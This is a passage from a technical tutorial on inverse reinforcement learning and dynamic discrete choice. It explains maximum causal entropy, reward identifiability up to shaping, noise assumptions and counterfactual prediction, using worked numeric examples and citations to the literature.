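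In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) defend this kind of split by showing that the maximum entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case *log loss*, the average of −log of the probability given to what actually happens. Predicting 10.5% each for B and C gives a loss of 0.66 however the decision-maker divides the 21% between them. Predicting 15% for B and 6% for C would give a loss of 0.78 if the decision-maker never chose B. This is a good reason to predict cautiously, but it is not evidence that the decision-maker is indifferent between B and C.

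The same weights also maximize the likelihood of the observed choices. The gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to θ is the model's predicted average features minus the demonstrator's, so the likelihood stops rising exactly when the two match. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the method from both feature matching and maximum likelihood. They point out that the likelihood version also works for rewards that are not linear in their parameters, although the original feature-matching justification no longer applies.

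### Why zero no longer fits everything

The suboptimality loss falls as θ shrinks, but the likelihood does not have this flaw. At θ = 0 the model's average features are (2/3, 2/3), well above the demonstrator's. The slope there is therefore (0.46, 0.55), so raising either weight from zero improves the fit. θ = 0 fits best only if the demonstrator's averages are also (2/3, 2/3), which here means choosing each option a third of the time.

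Multiplying the fitted weights by a constant shows how the length of θ now affects the predictions:

| Multiple of (1.66, 0.46) | A | B | C | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 25% | 16% | −0.74 |
| 1 | 79% | 15% | 6% | −0.64 |
| 2 | 96% | 3% | 1% | −0.85 |

Every row except the first ranks the options in the same order. If θ is too short, it predicts more mistakes than the data contain, and if it is too long, it predicts fewer, so the data determine its length as well as its direction. Over 100 choices, the difference between log-likelihoods of −1.10 and −0.64 per choice makes the data about 10²⁰ times as probable under the fitted objective as under the zero objective.

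The other degenerate objectives also lose their advantage. If each option has its own cost, (5, 5, 5) predicts equal frequencies just as (0, 0, 0) does, and both fit badly. The best-fitting costs are 0, 1.66 and 2.58, or those values with any constant added to all three, so the data now determine the differences between the costs.

A zero objective no longer fits all behavior under the softmax rule, but only because the rule includes the assumption that indifferent people choose at random instead of, say, always taking the first option on the list.

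Unlike scaled margins, the fit also depends on how often each option is chosen. With 60 choices of A, 5 of B and 35 of C, the fit is (2.48, −0.97). C is now chosen seven times as often as B, so the fit implies that the decision-maker likes the second feature.

### Demonstrators who never err

Perfect behaviour causes a new problem. If the decision-maker always picks A, the probability of the data is

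1 / (1 + exp(−θ1) + exp(−θ1 − 2θ2)).

The likelihood per choice is 0.71 at (1, 1) and 0.993 at (5, 5). It approaches 1 as θ grows but never reaches it, so no finite θ is best. The direction of θ is also undetermined. The objectives (1, 1) and (3, −1), which we could not distinguish before from a choice of A, still have the same likelihood. The first gives B and C costs of 1 and 3, and the second swaps those costs.

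A finite θ maximizes the likelihood only when the decision-maker's average features lie strictly inside the convex hull of the options, here the triangle ABC. Under exact optimality, only the zero cost fits such a point. If the decision-maker picks A and C half the time each, the average lies on side AC. The likelihood then keeps rising as θ grows in the direction (2, −1), which makes A and C equally good and B worse.

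Ziebart and colleagues (2010) assume for simplicity that every action has a positive probability, and note that letting the averages differ by a small amount ε avoids the difficulty. This tolerance is equivalent to a penalty of ε times the 1-norm of θ. When the decision-maker always picks A, a tolerance of 0.05 gives θ = (3.64, 0) and a tolerance of 0.01 gives θ = (5.29, 0). The tolerance determines the length of θ, and the 1-norm makes B and C equally bad. A penalty of 0.005 times the squared 2-norm instead gives θ = (3.47, 0.93), which makes C worse than B. The decision-maker has chosen neither B nor C, so this ranking comes only from the penalty.

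### Sequences of decisions

In a deterministic decision process, the analyst can treat each complete path as an option whose probability is proportional to e raised to the path's total reward. Listing all the paths is usually impossible, but a recursion backwards from the end of the process computes the sum over paths needed to normalize these probabilities.

Ziebart and colleagues used this method to learn how 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh chose their routes. The drivers had covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments, and the model described each path with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. The gains are modest but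 statistically significant. The method also gives a probability for every route, which maximum margin planning does not.

Some rewards give no valid distribution over paths when paths can be arbitrarily long. Suppose an agent at a junction can either stop or take one of two loops back to it, and both loops have the same reward. There are 2 paths with one loop, 4 with two loops and so on, so the sum over all paths is finite only if the reward for each loop is below −log 2, or about −0.69. A reward of zero is above this threshold, so it gives no valid distribution.

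When transitions are random, the 2008 paper multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, which is an approximation. Gleave and Toyer show that this produces risk-seeking behaviour, because a path with a large reward can have a high weight even if its transitions are unlikely. Suppose a safe action returns 1, and a gamble returns 5 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. The safe action has a weight of e ≈ 2.7 and the gamble has a weight of 0.1e⁵ + 0.9 ≈ 15.7, so the model predicts that the agent gambles 85% of the time, although the gamble's expected return is only 0.5.

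The causal version corrects this by maximizing *causal entropy*, the randomness of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. The solution is the choice rule used in dynamic discrete choice. Each action's probability is proportional to e raised to Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent averages over luck before comparing actions, and the predicted frequency of gambling falls to 38%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* explains that the two fields use the same model, though econometricians attribute the randomness to shocks in the payoffs of the actions and machine-learning researchers to an entropy bonus.

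To generate demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues added noise to the actions of a controller designed to hover a simulated helicopter. Maximum margin planning learned costs that led to poor control, because no cost made the noisy flights optimal. The controller optimal for the cost learned by maximum causal entropy always performed at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better.

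With zero reward, the causal model predicts the most random policy overall, which need not be uniform at each decision. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and the first fork offers either route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The causal model gives each route a probability of one third, so the agent takes the shared road two thirds of the time. A common alternative applies the softmax rule to the value of the best continuation after each action, which gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. If a driver chooses routes with those frequencies, an analyst using the alternative model infers indifference, while one using the causal model infers that route 3 is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69 more than either of the others.

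### A reward that only restates the policy

Even with unlimited data, the noisy choice rule does not determine the whole reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the rewards that produce a given policy are exactly

r(s,a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)],

where the temperature is 1 and ν can assign any number to each state. This is the formula that recovered rewards with the help of a reference action, but without a reference action nothing determines ν. For any choice of ν, Q(s,a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s), and the softmax of Q gives back π.

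The behaviour therefore determines the reward up to potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for rewards that may also depend on the next state, except that the behaviour then also leaves open how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action. They also prove it for the alternative model that applies the softmax rule to the best continuation.

If the analyst sets ν to zero everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls this a particularly simple representative of the rewards that fit. It is also a second kind of trivial answer, which fits because the analyst has copied the behaviour into it. Without an entropy term, the zero objective fits any behaviour because it predicts nothing.

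Log-policy rewards can still look like preferences. In the bus example, where a manager replaces 1% of new engines and 30% of worn ones, the rewards are −0.01 for keeping a new engine, −0.36 for keeping a worn one, −4.61 for replacing a new one and −1.20 for replacing a worn one. Every state has a value of zero, so future rewards give the manager no reason to prefer one action to another. The log-policy rewards therefore attribute the replacements entirely to their immediate payoff, and would do so even if the manager were planning years ahead. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods also tacitly assume that the demonstrator ignores the future, because they take the probability of an action to be proportional to e raised to its immediate reward.

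The same ambiguity affects rewards extracted from language models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method that treats the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or part of a word, as the action. A language model gives each possible token a score, or *logit*, and the softmax of these scores gives the probabilities. The method interprets the logits as Q and subtracts the value of the next state to get an *endogenous reward* for each token. But adding 5 to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged and moves reward between neighbouring tokens. Without discounting, the shaping terms cancel over a complete answer, so if finished answers have a value of zero, the rewards rank answers to the same prompt by their probability under the model. Interpreting this ranking as one of quality requires the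 method's assumption that the training text is near-optimal expert behaviour. The survey also warns that reward signals can become entangled with the policy's own possibly suboptimal probabilities.

### Selecting among the rewards that fit

More varied demonstrations can determine most of ν. Cao and colleagues show that two policies can determine an agent's reward up to a constant if the agent has the same reward under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Each policy gives an expression for the reward with its own unknown ν. With n states and k actions, equating the two expressions gives nk equations in 2n unknowns.

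With only one environment, an analyst can instead assume that the reward has a simple structure. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward change during a task, so every time step has its own ν. They call recovering any reward that fits "not particularly meaningful". One of their methods looks for the reward that changes least often. It works backwards from the end of the task, keeps the reward constant for as long as a single reward can explain the policy, and then starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time.

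They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps and five changes in the true reward. Given the exact policy, it found all five. With estimated policies it needed a great deal of data:

| Simulated trajectories | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

The method allows for errors in the estimated probabilities, so with less data a simpler reward can explain them. The other method is designed to find rewards that combine as few features as possible, by minimizing a convex substitute for the rank of the matrix whose columns are the rewards at each time step. In a test where the agent's interest shifted between a home and a source of water, this method recovered both features. In each test the true reward had the structure that the method assumes, so the results show that the methods work when their assumptions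 hold. They give no evidence that a real agent's reward changes rarely or depends on few features. Even a reward that never changes is determined only up to a constant, because adding the same amount at all 50 steps does not affect the policy.

Adversarial imitation learning selects a cost function c with a regularizer, a penalty ψ(c). *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) analyses learning a cost by maximum causal entropy and then computing the best policy for it. If ψ is constant, the resulting policy has the expert's discounted visit counts for every state-action pair. The costs are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints that make the counts match. Any policy's visit counts already satisfy the flow equations, so some of these constraints are redundant and the multipliers are not unique, which is the same freedom that shaping gives.

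Exact matching is not useful with a finite sample. In a large environment the expert's recorded trajectories miss most states and actions, and a policy that matched them would never go anywhere the recordings did not. A different ψ relaxes the matching. In general, the policy minimizes

ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) − H,

where ρ and ρ_E are the visit counts of the learner and the expert, H is the causal entropy, and ψ* is a measure of mismatch derived from ψ. The regularizer in their own algorithm leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that stays finite even if one of them gives some outcomes a probability of zero. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states the resulting problem as minimizing this divergence minus λ times the entropy.

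Another regularizer allows only costs that are weighted sums of features, with the 2-norm of the weights at most 1, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. For the noisy example, this gives weights of (0.88, 0.47) and predicts A 63% of the time instead of 79%. Zero weights satisfy the constraint but have a lower likelihood, so the analyst doesn't need the nonconvex requirement that the norm equal 1. Raising the limit makes the predicted choices less random until it reaches 1.72, the norm of the unrestricted fit, after which it has no effect. If each option has its own cost, a very light penalty on the squared costs selects the version that averages zero. This removes the arbitrary constant only because the analyst has chosen to prefer small costs.

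### Temperature and the shape of the noise

The fit of (1.66, 0.46) has a definite length only because the analyst has fixed the amount of noise. With a temperature λ, the choice rule is

p(x) ∝ exp(−θ·φ(x)/λ),

and the data determine only θ/λ. At λ = 10, the same choices give (16.6, 4.6). As λ approaches zero for a fixed θ, the decision-maker almost always picks the best option, and scale invariance returns.

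The temperature matters when an analyst compares people. Suppose a second decision-maker chooses A, B and C 58%, 25% and 16% of the time, as in the second row of the earlier table. That person may care half as much about both features as the first, or care as much but make noisier choices. Both explanations produce the same frequencies. An analyst who sets λ = 1 for everyone assumes the first explanation.

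Ratios of weights do not depend on λ, so an analyst can report them in familiar units. Ziebart and colleagues expressed the taxi drivers' costs in seconds by fixing the speed of interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. In these units, each additional road segment had a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds.

The best argument for the noisy choice rule is that people make mistakes, and the pattern of their mistakes contains information. In the example, C costs 0.92 more than B, and B costs 1.66 more than A. A decision-maker who never erred would always pick A and reveal neither gap. Skalse and colleagues similarly find that noiseless comparisons between two trajectories reveal only which is better, while comparisons with softmax noise also reveal by how much. They add that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

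A different kind of mistake shows how much the assumed form of the noise matters. Suppose the decision-maker usually picks the best option, but loses concentration 31.5% of the time and then picks at random. If A is best, the frequencies are 79, 10.5 and 10.5%. The softmax fit to these data is (2.02, 0), which gives the second feature no weight. But this decision-maker would produce the same frequencies under any objective that makes A the only best option, including (1, 1), where C costs three times as much as B. These objectives fill the interior of the original 117-degree wedge, and the data can't narrow them further unless we assume the softmax rule, which reduces them to a single point.

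Even two similar choice rules can imply different relative sizes for the same preferences. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 84.1% of the time in one comparison and 97.7% of the time in another. If the noise is normally distributed, the utility gap in the second comparison is twice as large as in the first. Under the softmax rule, it is 2.25 times as large.

### How the analyst lists the options

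The softmax rule takes equal probability for every listed option as its baseline, so the result depends on what counts as a separate option. Suppose the analyst lists C twice, perhaps because two delivery companies offer an identical service, and the 6% divides equally between the two entries. The decision-maker has not changed, but each copy is now only a fifth as common as B, and the weight on the second feature rises from 0.46 to 0.80. Listing other options more than once gives:

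| List of options | Inferred θ |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1.66, 0.46) |
| A, B, C, C | (1.66, 0.80) |
| A, B, B, C | (2.35, 0.11) |
| A, B, B, B, C | (2.76, −0.09) |

In the last row, the decision-maker appears to like the second feature because each copy of B gets only 5% of the choices, less than C's 6%. In general, listing an option m times adds log m to its inferred cost. The suboptimality loss and the margin methods avoid this problem because they compare the demonstration with the best or closest alternative, and a second copy of that alternative does not change the comparison.

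Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but near-duplicates are common when the options are paths. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested how near-duplicates affect people's choices. Participants chose a path around an obstacle in a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. For a second group, the researchers added two more paths on the right that were similar to the first and equally long. Under the softmax rule, the share going left should have fallen to 23%, but it was 41%, a statistically significant difference.

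Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options there are. Treating the three paths on the right as one option gives a prediction of 47.5%, which was compatible with the observed 41%. But the second group had only 37 people, so the test could not have detected a moderate error in the new rule. The analyst also has to choose a measure of similarity and a *bandwidth*, the distance at which options stop counting as similar, much as they have to choose the distance in a scaled margin.

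Researchers sometimes shorten the list of alternatives to save computing time. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, compared each taxi route only with a class of reasonably good alternatives rather than with all paths below some length. A shorter list also changes the baseline, because a route that looks unremarkable among good alternatives may seem like strong evidence of a preference among thousands of bad ones.

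### Systematic mistakes

The softmax rule assumes that mistakes are random and that worse mistakes are rarer. If mistakes favour a particular option for some other reason, the analyst interprets them as a preference. Suppose the decision-maker is indifferent between B and C and would choose each 10.5% of the time, but an ordering page lists C at the bottom, where some people miss it. If this moves 4.5 percentage points from C to B, the frequencies become 79, 15 and 6%, and the fitted weights are again (1.66, 0.46), although the true weights are (2.02, 0). More observations of the same page would make the analyst more confident in the wrong weights.

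Skalse and Abate discuss two biases that have this effect in sequences of decisions. Standard methods assume that people discount the future by a constant factor per unit of time, but much evidence suggests that they discount hyperbolically, giving a short delay disproportionate weight when it is imminent. Standard methods also assume that people are neutral towards risk, but people often avoid it. An analyst who sees someone repeatedly put off a medical appointment may conclude that the person does not value the result, when they do value it but overweight today's inconvenience. Skalse and Abate report that experiments with incorrect models of behaviour have found large errors in the inferred rewards.

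Choices alone can't determine both the objective and the pattern of mistakes. If the temperature in the example may be any nonzero number, (1.66, 0.46) with λ = 1 and (−1.66, −0.46) with λ = −1 give the same probabilities. The first describes a decision-maker who usually gets what it wants, and the second describes one with the opposite preferences who usually gets what it doesn't want. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that learning both the objective and the pattern of mistakes from a single stream of behaviour always admits degenerate solutions, even if the method favours simple explanations.

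## What the arbitrary choice changes when the objective is reused

In the original situation, all objectives that make the demonstrated choice the only optimal one predict the same behaviour, so picking one arbitrarily is often harmless. If the situation changes, objectives that fitted equally well can predict different behaviour.

### A new option

Suppose the decision-maker who picked A = (0,0) over B = (1,0) and C = (1,2) can now also pick D = (−1,1), which has less of the first feature than A and more of the second. A costs zero under every θ, and D costs θ2 − θ1. The objectives that the earlier methods returned give different predictions:

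| Inferred θ | How the analyst obtained it | Cost of D | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Equal margins | −1 | D |
| (1, 0.618) | Incenter | −0.38 | D |
| (2, −1) | 1-norm of 1, noisy data | −3 | D |
| (1, 1) | Margins scaled by the sum of absolute differences | 0 | A or D |
| (1, 2) | Margins scaled by squared distance | 1 | A |
| (0, 1) | 2-norm of 1, noisy data | 1 | A or B |

An analyst who scales the margins by ordinary distance predicts D, and one who squares the distance predicts A, although both have seen only the choice of A. D is better than A whenever θ1 > θ2, which holds in 72 of the wedge's 117 degrees.

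A general test of whether the evidence settles such a prediction uses the difference in features between each rejected option and the demonstration. If a new option's difference from the demonstration is a sum of nonnegative multiples of these differences, no consistent objective makes it better than the demonstration, because every consistent objective assigns each of them a nonnegative cost. Otherwise, by Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, some consistent objective makes the new option better.

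In the example, the differences are (1,0) and (1,2). The option (2,1) equals 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second, so it is never better than A. The option (−1,−1) is the negative of half the first plus half the second, so it is always at least as good as A. These two cases cover 127 of the 360 degrees of possible directions from A to a new option. In the other 233 degrees, which include the direction of D, the prediction depends on how the analyst chose among the consistent objectives.

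The softmax fit to the noisy data, (1.66, 0.46), gives a more precise prediction, that D would get 72% of the choices. That precision comes from the assumed form of the noise, which the analyst now has to trust for an option nobody has been offered yet.

### When a degenerate term stays neutral

A degenerate cost Eᵀμ gives every x that satisfies Ex = f the same total cost, μ·f. If f changes, this total can change, but it is still the same for every x that satisfies the new constraints. Changing E can make the totals differ, because the cost still uses the old E.

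Suppose suppliers A, B and C each sell a product in one-unit packages, and a buyer who needs one unit picks A. The costs per package (0, 1, 3) and (5, 6, 8) both explain this choice. If the buyer needs two units, f doubles and the totals become 0, 2 and 6 under the first list and 10, 12 and 16 under the second, so both still predict A. If the buyer still needs one unit but B doubles the size of its package, and the buyer can take half of one, the row (1, 1, 1) of E becomes (1, 2, 1). The totals are then 0, 0.5 and 3 under the first list, which still predicts A, and 5, 3 and 8 under the second, which now predicts B.

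A new road also changes E. The degenerate costs of 3, 6, 3, 7 and 4 minutes in the small road network made every route from S to T cost 10 minutes. If planners add a direct road from S to T that costs 8 minutes, these costs predict that all drivers will use it, whereas costs of zero on the old roads, which explained past behaviour equally well, predict that no drivers will.

In a Markov decision process, the equations are the flow equations. The starting probabilities are on the right-hand side, in the role of f, while the transition probabilities and the discount factor belong to E. A shaping term therefore stays neutral when the agent starts somewhere else, but it may not when the transitions or the discount factor change. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend a result of Metelli and colleagues that makes this visible. Every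 reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal has the form

r(s,a) = −ζ(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where ζ is zero for demonstrated actions and zero or positive for all others. The first term penalizes actions that the agent avoided. The rest is potential shaping, and it contains both the original discount factor and the original transitions.

### A shaping term that becomes an incentive

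Consider an agent that can be outside or inside a room. In either place it can stay or go through the door. Let γ = 0.9, and let v be 0 outside and 10 inside. The shaping formula gives these rewards:

| | Stay | Go through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | 0 | −9 |
| Inside | 1 | 10 |

Every policy has a value of 0 starting outside and 10 starting inside. For example, entering and staying inside has a value of −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0.

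Now suppose the door jams and an agent inside can no longer leave. The table still gives a reward of 10 for trying, so trying forever is worth 100, while staying still is worth 10. For an agent outside, the best plan is now to enter, at a reward of −9, and then keep pushing at the jammed door, which is worth 81 in total. In the old environment, all plans were equally good under this reward.

To find out how much incentive a shaping term leaves behind, add γ′E′[v(s′)] − v(s) to it, where γ′ and E′ refer to the new environment. This addition is neutral there, and what remains is

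γ′E′[v(s′)] − γE[v(s′)].

For an attempt to leave through the jammed door, this is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If the door jams 1% of the time, it is 0.09. But the original behaviour puts no limit on v, and if v were 10,000 inside the room, a 1% chance of jamming would give 90.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. With γ′ = 0.95 and a working door, each step that ends inside gets an extra reward of 0.5, so the agent goes in and stays. With γ′ = 0.8 the extra reward is −1, so the agent stays outside. Xu and colleagues find that, when demonstrations are scarce, fitting a reward with a smaller discount factor than the expert's often gives better policies. They select the reward and discount factor as a pair, and the shaping formula suggests keeping the two together, because planning with that reward and the expert's true discount factor could introduce a similar incentive.

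Letting the reward depend on the actual next state solves part of the problem. The shaping term is then v(s) − γv(s′), and a failed attempt to leave gets 10 − 9 = 1, the same as staying. Skalse and Abate prove that this form stays neutral under any transition probabilities and any start state, as long as the discount factor is unchanged. However, such a reward also lets the analyst move reward between an action's possible outcomes, and these changes are neutral only under the original probabilities.

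Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right ends up to the right, above right or below right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives these outcomes 3, 0 and 0, and another gives them −1, 2 and 2. Both average 1, so they can't be distinguished on the slippery grid. On a grid where the agent never slips, the first reward gives 3 for going right and the second gives −1.

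They also prove a general result for optimal, softmax and maximum causal entropy behaviour. After any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, two rewards that explain the same original behaviour can be as far apart as the distance measure they use allows. The same holds after any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state. This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for every reward, but an analyst with good reason to expect a simple reward may do much better.

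### Transfer with state-only rewards

One common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. This excludes the shaping term in the room example, since the agent would have to receive the same reward outside whether it stayed or went in. Fu and colleagues built this restriction into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and tested it by changing the environment after learning the reward. They moved the wall in a maze and, in a separate test, disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, which then needed a new gait. Training a new policy on the learned state-only reward worked in both tests, while rewards that also depended on the action transferred poorly.

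These tests suit the state-only restriction because the goals were to reach a place or move forward. If the demonstrator also cares about effort or fuel, part of its reward depends on the action, and that part has to be attributed to something else in a state-only model.

Even when rewards depend only on the state, different objectives can make the same behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, that it passes on the way. If someone moves the walls so that y is no longer on the way, the two rewards can make different paths optimal.

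### Which economic predictions survive

Econometricians have studied the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, where they call a prediction about a changed situation a *counterfactual*. A counterfactual is *identified* if all the models that fit the data lead to the same prediction. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), in *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit*, show that the usual data on firms entering and leaving a market can't separate an incumbent's fixed cost, a new firm's entry cost and the scrap value a firm receives when it leaves.

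The room example shows why, if "inside" and "outside" mean in and out of the market. Raising the scrap value by 10, the entry cost by 9 and the operating profit by 1 per period adds exactly the rewards in that table, so the firms behave the same way. To get a single answer, researchers usually set one of the unknown amounts to zero.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) examines how the arbitrary choice affects predictions about a subsidy that cuts entry costs by a percentage. If the researcher sets the fixed cost to zero, the estimated profits are too high, and the entry costs and scrap values must also be high to match the observed choices. The model then exaggerates the subsidy's effect, because firms appear to gain by entering and leaving repeatedly. If the researcher sets the scrap value to zero instead,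 the estimated entry cost is low or even negative, and the predicted effect may have the wrong sign.

A calculation with only two states shows how large the differences can be. Suppose that firms outside the market enter 20% of the time and firms inside leave 20% of the time. Assume the softmax rule with a temperature of 1, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0 for staying out. Each row of the table fits these frequencies exactly:

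| Scrap value | Entry cost | Operating profit per period | Entry rate after a 20% cut in the entry cost | Entry rate after a subsidy of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1.87 | −0.36 | 17% | 31% |
| 0 | 2.63 | 0.14 | 25% | 31% |
| 10 | 11.63 | 1.14 | 48% | 31% |

A fixed subsidy adds a known amount to the reward for entering, so the unknown part of the entry cost doesn't matter, but a percentage cut multiplies the unknown part too. In the top row, the entry cost is negative, so firms receive something for entering, and cutting that cost by a fifth makes entry less attractive.

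Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive a general test from the equation

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, with A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹.

Here r_J lists the unknown rewards of a reference action J in each state, r_a lists those of another action, and the analyst can compute A_a and b_a from the data. A counterfactual is identified if r_J cancels out of the equation for the new behaviour. Adding a known amount to r_a changes only the known part. Multiplying r_a alone by 0.8 leaves a term −0.2A_a r_J, and new transition probabilities replace A_a with a different matrix. Their results for common counterfactuals are:

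| Change | Is the new behaviour identified? |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to the rewards | Yes |
| Remove an action, leaving the states as they are | Yes |
| Change some rewards by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Give one group of agents another group's rewards | Only in special cases |
| Change the transition probabilities | Generally no |

The result for removing an action depends on the choices being noisy. In the three-option example, the decision-maker picked A 79 times, B 15 times and C 6 times. If it can no longer pick A, the softmax rule predicts 71% for B and 29% for C, whatever constant the analyst has added to the costs. If it had always picked A, the analyst could not tell from the data which of the other two it prefers.

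Predicting behaviour is also easier than predicting welfare. Doubling every reward changes behaviour in the same way in all three rows of the entry table. But a firm already in the market gains 10 more in value in the bottom row than in the middle one, because the doubling also applies to the arbitrary part of the reward.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues then use data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected these restrictions using land resale prices, which gave independent evidence about the value of fields. The original and corrected models predict the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but their predicted responses to a higher replanting cost, which resembles a tax on fertilizer, differ even in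 direction.

Such outside evidence is rare, but it is the most direct way to replace an arbitrary zero. In the shipping industry, where new-ship and demolition prices are available, Kalouptsidi had found that scrap values vary greatly with conditions, so setting them to zero everywhere would be a poor approximation. Assumptions about the form of the rewards can also help. Many published studies predict the effect of greater market volatility, which changes the transition probabilities. Most of these predictions are identified if the researchers' assumptions about the form of the rewards are correct.

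### Observing the agent in several environments

An analyst who can design new choices may be able to replace assumptions with evidence. In the running example, offering a choice between A and D would show whether θ1 is greater than θ2. To learn as much as possible from each choice, the analyst can pick the new option so that the line on which it ties with A halves the remaining wedge. Seven such choices narrow the wedge from 117 degrees to less than 1 degree.

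Amin and Singh use the same idea in Markov decision processes with a reward for each state. They first find the best and worst states by having the agent choose between two states at a time, testing many pairs in the same environment. For every other state, they then offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.

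Suppose the true costs of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3. If rewards are scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), B has a reward of 2/3. At α = 1/2 the gamble is worth 1/2, so the agent stays in B. At α = 1/4 it is worth 3/4, so the agent gambles. At α = 3/8 it is worth 5/8, so the agent stays. After these three environments, the analyst knows that the reward for B is between 5/8 and 3/4.

One environment can contain such a gamble for every state, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to locate all the others between them.

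The small number depends on demanding assumptions. The analyst must be able to set every transition probability and observe what the agent would do in every state. The agent must understand each new environment immediately, act optimally in it and keep the same reward throughout. It must also be risk-neutral, because the method infers rewards from gambles. A risk-averse agent would stay in B at values of α where the gamble has the higher expected reward, so the inferred reward for B would be too high.

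When the analyst can choose only among certain environments, Amin and Singh recommend picking the one guaranteed to remove the most volume from the consistent set. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. Computing the exact choice is impractical, so they approximate it by sampling environments and rewards.

Amin and Singh ran their tests on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only add walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With Ng and Russell's selection rule and a single maze, even the best combination of maze and penalty weight left at least one square's reward off by more than 5. They report that choosing a series of mazes to shrink the set of rewards consistent with the observed behavior was effective at identifying the rewards. This approach is practical for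 studying a laboratory animal in a maze or a user of a website.

### Reporting the whole set

Without new experiments, the analyst can report every objective that fits instead of choosing one. For A, B and C, the analyst would report the whole wedge and predict "A or D" after D is added. This is less useful than a single prediction, but it shows which part of the answer the evidence supports.

Ahmadi and colleagues apply this idea to repeated noisy measurements of a single decision, such as a patient's daily food records. They look for one feasible decision that is optimal for some cost and close to all the observations, then report the full cone of costs that make it optimal. If the analyst measures closeness by squared distance, the problem depends only on the average observation, so its size does not grow with the number of observations. With 50 variables and 10,000 observations, the median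 run took 8 milliseconds. The standard mixed-integer formulation, which estimates a separate optimal decision for each observation, reached its time limit with 100 observations.

The reported cone depends on estimating the decision correctly. In the noisy three-option example, the average choice is (0.21, 0.12), and the nearest point on the edge of the triangle is (0.21, 0), between A and B. Only multiples of (0,1) make that point optimal, so the report would contain a single direction. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore add a step that moves the estimate to a corner if the fit remains good enough. Moving it to A would restore the 117-degree wedge. They prove that under squared loss the two steps find the true corner, and hence its full cone, with a probability that approaches 1 as observations accumulate. The proof assumes that the observations are noisy measurements of one decision. If the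 decision-maker actually chooses B and C some of the time, more data will not bring the average closer to A.

### Choosing an action from the set

Sometimes the analyst must act on the decision-maker's behalf and has to pick one action instead of answering "A or D". Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three approaches. The analyst can plan with any reward that fits the observed behavior, minimize the largest possible loss over all such rewards, or minimize the average loss over them. They consider the first too optimistic and the second often too cautious and hard to compute.

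Minimizing the largest loss also makes the decision depend on the choice of norm again. If all consistent θ are scaled to a 2-norm of 1, A could be up to 1.34 worse than the best option and D up to 1 worse, so D is safer. If they are scaled to a 1-norm of 1, the largest loss is 1 for both.

Because values are linear in the reward, the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the *centroid*. In the example, averaging all consistent θ with a 2-norm of 1 gives the direction (1, 0.618), so the analyst picks D, whose average loss is 0.27 lower than A's.

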